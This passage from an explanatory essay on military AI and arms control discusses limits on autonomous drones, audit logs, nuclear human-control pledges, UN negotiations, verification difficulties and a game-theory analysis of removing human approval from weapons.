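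Limiting where and how long a weapon may operate leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes. A drone that hunts for six hours within 20 kilometres of the island covers four times the area for three times as long as one that hunts for two hours within 10 kilometres. If harmless ships and aircraft turn up evenly across the area, the first drone has 12 times as many chances to attack one. The current US directive already requires designers to keep engagements within the time and area that commanders intend. Such limits can also ease the pressure to strike first if they keep drones away from the other side's missile launchers. The limits fail if jamming or false navigation signals mislead the drone about its position. Red also cannot tell from a distance what limits Blue has programmed.

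Logs can help prevent future exchanges, though they cannot stop one already under way. The Senate draft would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would set up a repository of failures and near misses. People would then have to review these records. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that in a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, three out of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026.

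The same draft would have the Pentagon's testing office check that weapons work "against adaptive adversaries". This matters because, in the Go experiments, KataGo's repairs held only until someone trained a new attacker. But to be 95 per cent confident that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 engagements, Blue needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a single failure. If Blue installs a new model every month, that means 100 trials a day, and even these rely on a guess at Red's software. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang.

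The last of these brakes, applied to forecasts, could reduce the pressure to strike first. In the strait, Red's software gave a 14 per cent chance of attack based on outdated records. It could instead have displayed "14 per cent if Blue still behaves as it used to, 4 per cent if Blue now moves its launchers whenever its own software gives a warning". The commander could then ask the intelligence staff which of these describes Blue's current behaviour. Similarly, an LLM adviser could answer a question 20 times and display all the answers.

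Showing the uncertainty in a forecast can make an arms race worse, because cautious planners order more weapons when the range of estimates is wider. Requiring planners to state how much of each order is a safety margin would help.

### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea have not, and North Korea may be among the states most tempted to automate.

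These pledges address first-strike pressure. If Red believes that no program can launch Blue's missiles, it has less reason to fear a fault in Blue's computers. The promise is easy to make because no government wants to give up this decision. But it covers only the final step, and does not limit AI in early warning, tracking the other side's launchers or drawing up options. A president who has eight minutes and a screen showing "missile attack, 99 per cent" can keep the promise and still start a war because of a software error. The Senate draft has a similar gap, because it would ban AI from deciding to launch but let it help choose nuclear targets.

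The United States and Russia have resisted going further. Both opposed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, which a UN committee approved by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers more systems but is not binding. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They have pledged to train personnel to resist automation bias, test systems across their expected uses and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible protections against fast reactions, but neither China nor Russia has joined, so the declaration does not apply to both sides of the most important rivalries. The first version also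 called for human control over nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before other countries endorsed the declaration.

Washington's support for such statements has since weakened. In February 2026 the United States, like China, Russia and Israel, declined to sign a declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

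### An incidents agreement for drones

Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a narrower agreement in 2021, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Warships from the two navies had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding. The 1972 agreement required them to keep clear of each other, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships and set up regular meetings where officers could review complaints. It did not limit how many ships either navy could build.

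An equivalent for autonomous systems could set a minimum distance between rival drones, reserve a radio signal for "I am returning to base" and give both headquarters a telephone line for reporting a stray drone. If the two drones that met in five seconds had started 3 kilometres apart instead of 300 metres, they would have taken 54 seconds to meet, and an officer on duty might have been able to stop an attack in that time.

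Each side could check most of this with its own radar, which would show whether a drone had kept its distance, so neither would have to reveal its code. That makes this the most promising of the agreements for preventing a flash war. It would do nothing about arms racing and would be little use once a war had started. It also depends on both sides wanting to avoid incidents. A government that flies drones close to its neighbour's ships to intimidate them would be giving up a tactic it values.

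### The UN talks after November 2026

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The text the expert group adopted in September affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it refers only to international humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. According to RTVI's account of the Washington Post's reporting, American and Russian diplomats also removed a requirement for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

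These cuts matter a great deal for strategic stability. Humanitarian law governs how armies fight, especially how they treat civilians. Two drone swarms could destroy each other over an empty sea without violating it and still start a war. The part of the text most relevant to that danger was its language on predictability.

The convention's review conference in November could have begun negotiations on a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The countries agreed on a compromise early on 21 November, after negotiating overnight. The expert group has two years to develop an "instrument" and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding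 treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

Both reactions are reasonable. After more than ten years of discussion, governments have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument, but states with some of the most advanced weapons can still veto the result. Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as others did with landmines. In October, 163 states backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence them through public opinion and their allies, but it could not slow an exchange between two countries that had not signed.

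### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked the same from outside, but they carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutron emissions.

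Inspectors have no comparable way to tell a drone that waits for approval from an identical one that doesn't. The difference may be one setting, which an engineer could change after the inspectors leave. Reading the code would not settle the matter either, because a trained model consists of billions of numbers, and researchers cannot yet reliably predict from them what it will do in a new situation. Fujimoto and Benz judge the methods for doing this too immature to produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

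Openness also carries a military risk. If Blue gave Red's inspectors a copy of its drone software to prove that it was safe, Red could practise against the copy to find weaknesses, as KataGo's attacker did.

Inspectors could look at hardware instead. A treaty might require a physical switch that keeps the warhead unarmed until a radio signal arrives. Inspectors could examine the switch, but they could not tell whether a person or a program would send the signal. Logs could settle some disputes after an incident. Every evening, each side could send the other a digital fingerprint of that day's records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. If a drone strayed across the strait, Blue could later release the relevant record and Red could check it against the fingerprint, although this would not detect a record falsified before the fingerprint was made.

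Fujimoto and Benz propose that AI researchers and arms-control specialists develop better methods together. They concede that it may be too early for formal limits and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without capping anyone's weapons. They also note that private companies lead AI development and that the technology may have changed by the time negotiators finish.

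Direct limits on an arms race look harder still. Ukraine alone builds far too many drones for anyone to count under a treaty. Large uncrewed fighters that need runways would be easier to count. But even New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian strategic nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Does restraint help the less scrupulous?

In the June memorandum, Trump said that America's competitors were using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Pentagon's January strategy also argued for speed, and according to NDTV the revised targeting doctrine warns that future warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". On this view, a country that keeps human approval when its enemy does not will lose the first minutes of a war, and perhaps the whole war. The argument is strongest when compliance is hardest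 to verify, because a country that keeps to the limits cannot know whether its rival is cheating.

The reply is that war is not a contest in which one side always gains what the other loses. Fujimoto and Benz trace this idea to Schelling and treat it as the basis of arms control. Both sides lose from an accidental war, so both can gain from a rule that prevents one. Which argument is right depends on how large the accident risk is compared with the military advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a side gains 3 units by being the only one to remove human approval, and its rival loses 3. In one case accidents are rare and cost each side 1 unit on average if one side has removed approval and 3 if both have. In the other, they are common and cost 4 and 10. Blue's results are then:

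| | Accidents rare | Accidents common |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep human approval | 0 | 0 |
| Only Blue removes it | +2 | −1 |
| Only Red removes it | −4 | −7 |
| Both remove it | −3 | −10 |

If accidents are rare, Blue and Red each do better by removing approval, whatever the other does. Both then end up at −3, although both would prefer 0. An agreement would help them, but each would be tempted to break it, so they would need a way to check compliance. If accidents are common, Blue does better by keeping approval even when Red has removed it, and no agreement is necessary.

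Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth, partly because armed forces keep most of their near misses secret. A government that hears every day about its rival's drones and seldom about its own software's failures will probably assume the first column is right. Sharing records of failures, even just among allies, could correct that.

The choice is also less stark than the table makes it look. Requiring human approval to attack a launcher but not to shoot down a missile gives up little speed where speed matters most. And an unreliable weapon can harm its own side whatever the enemy does, as when American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.
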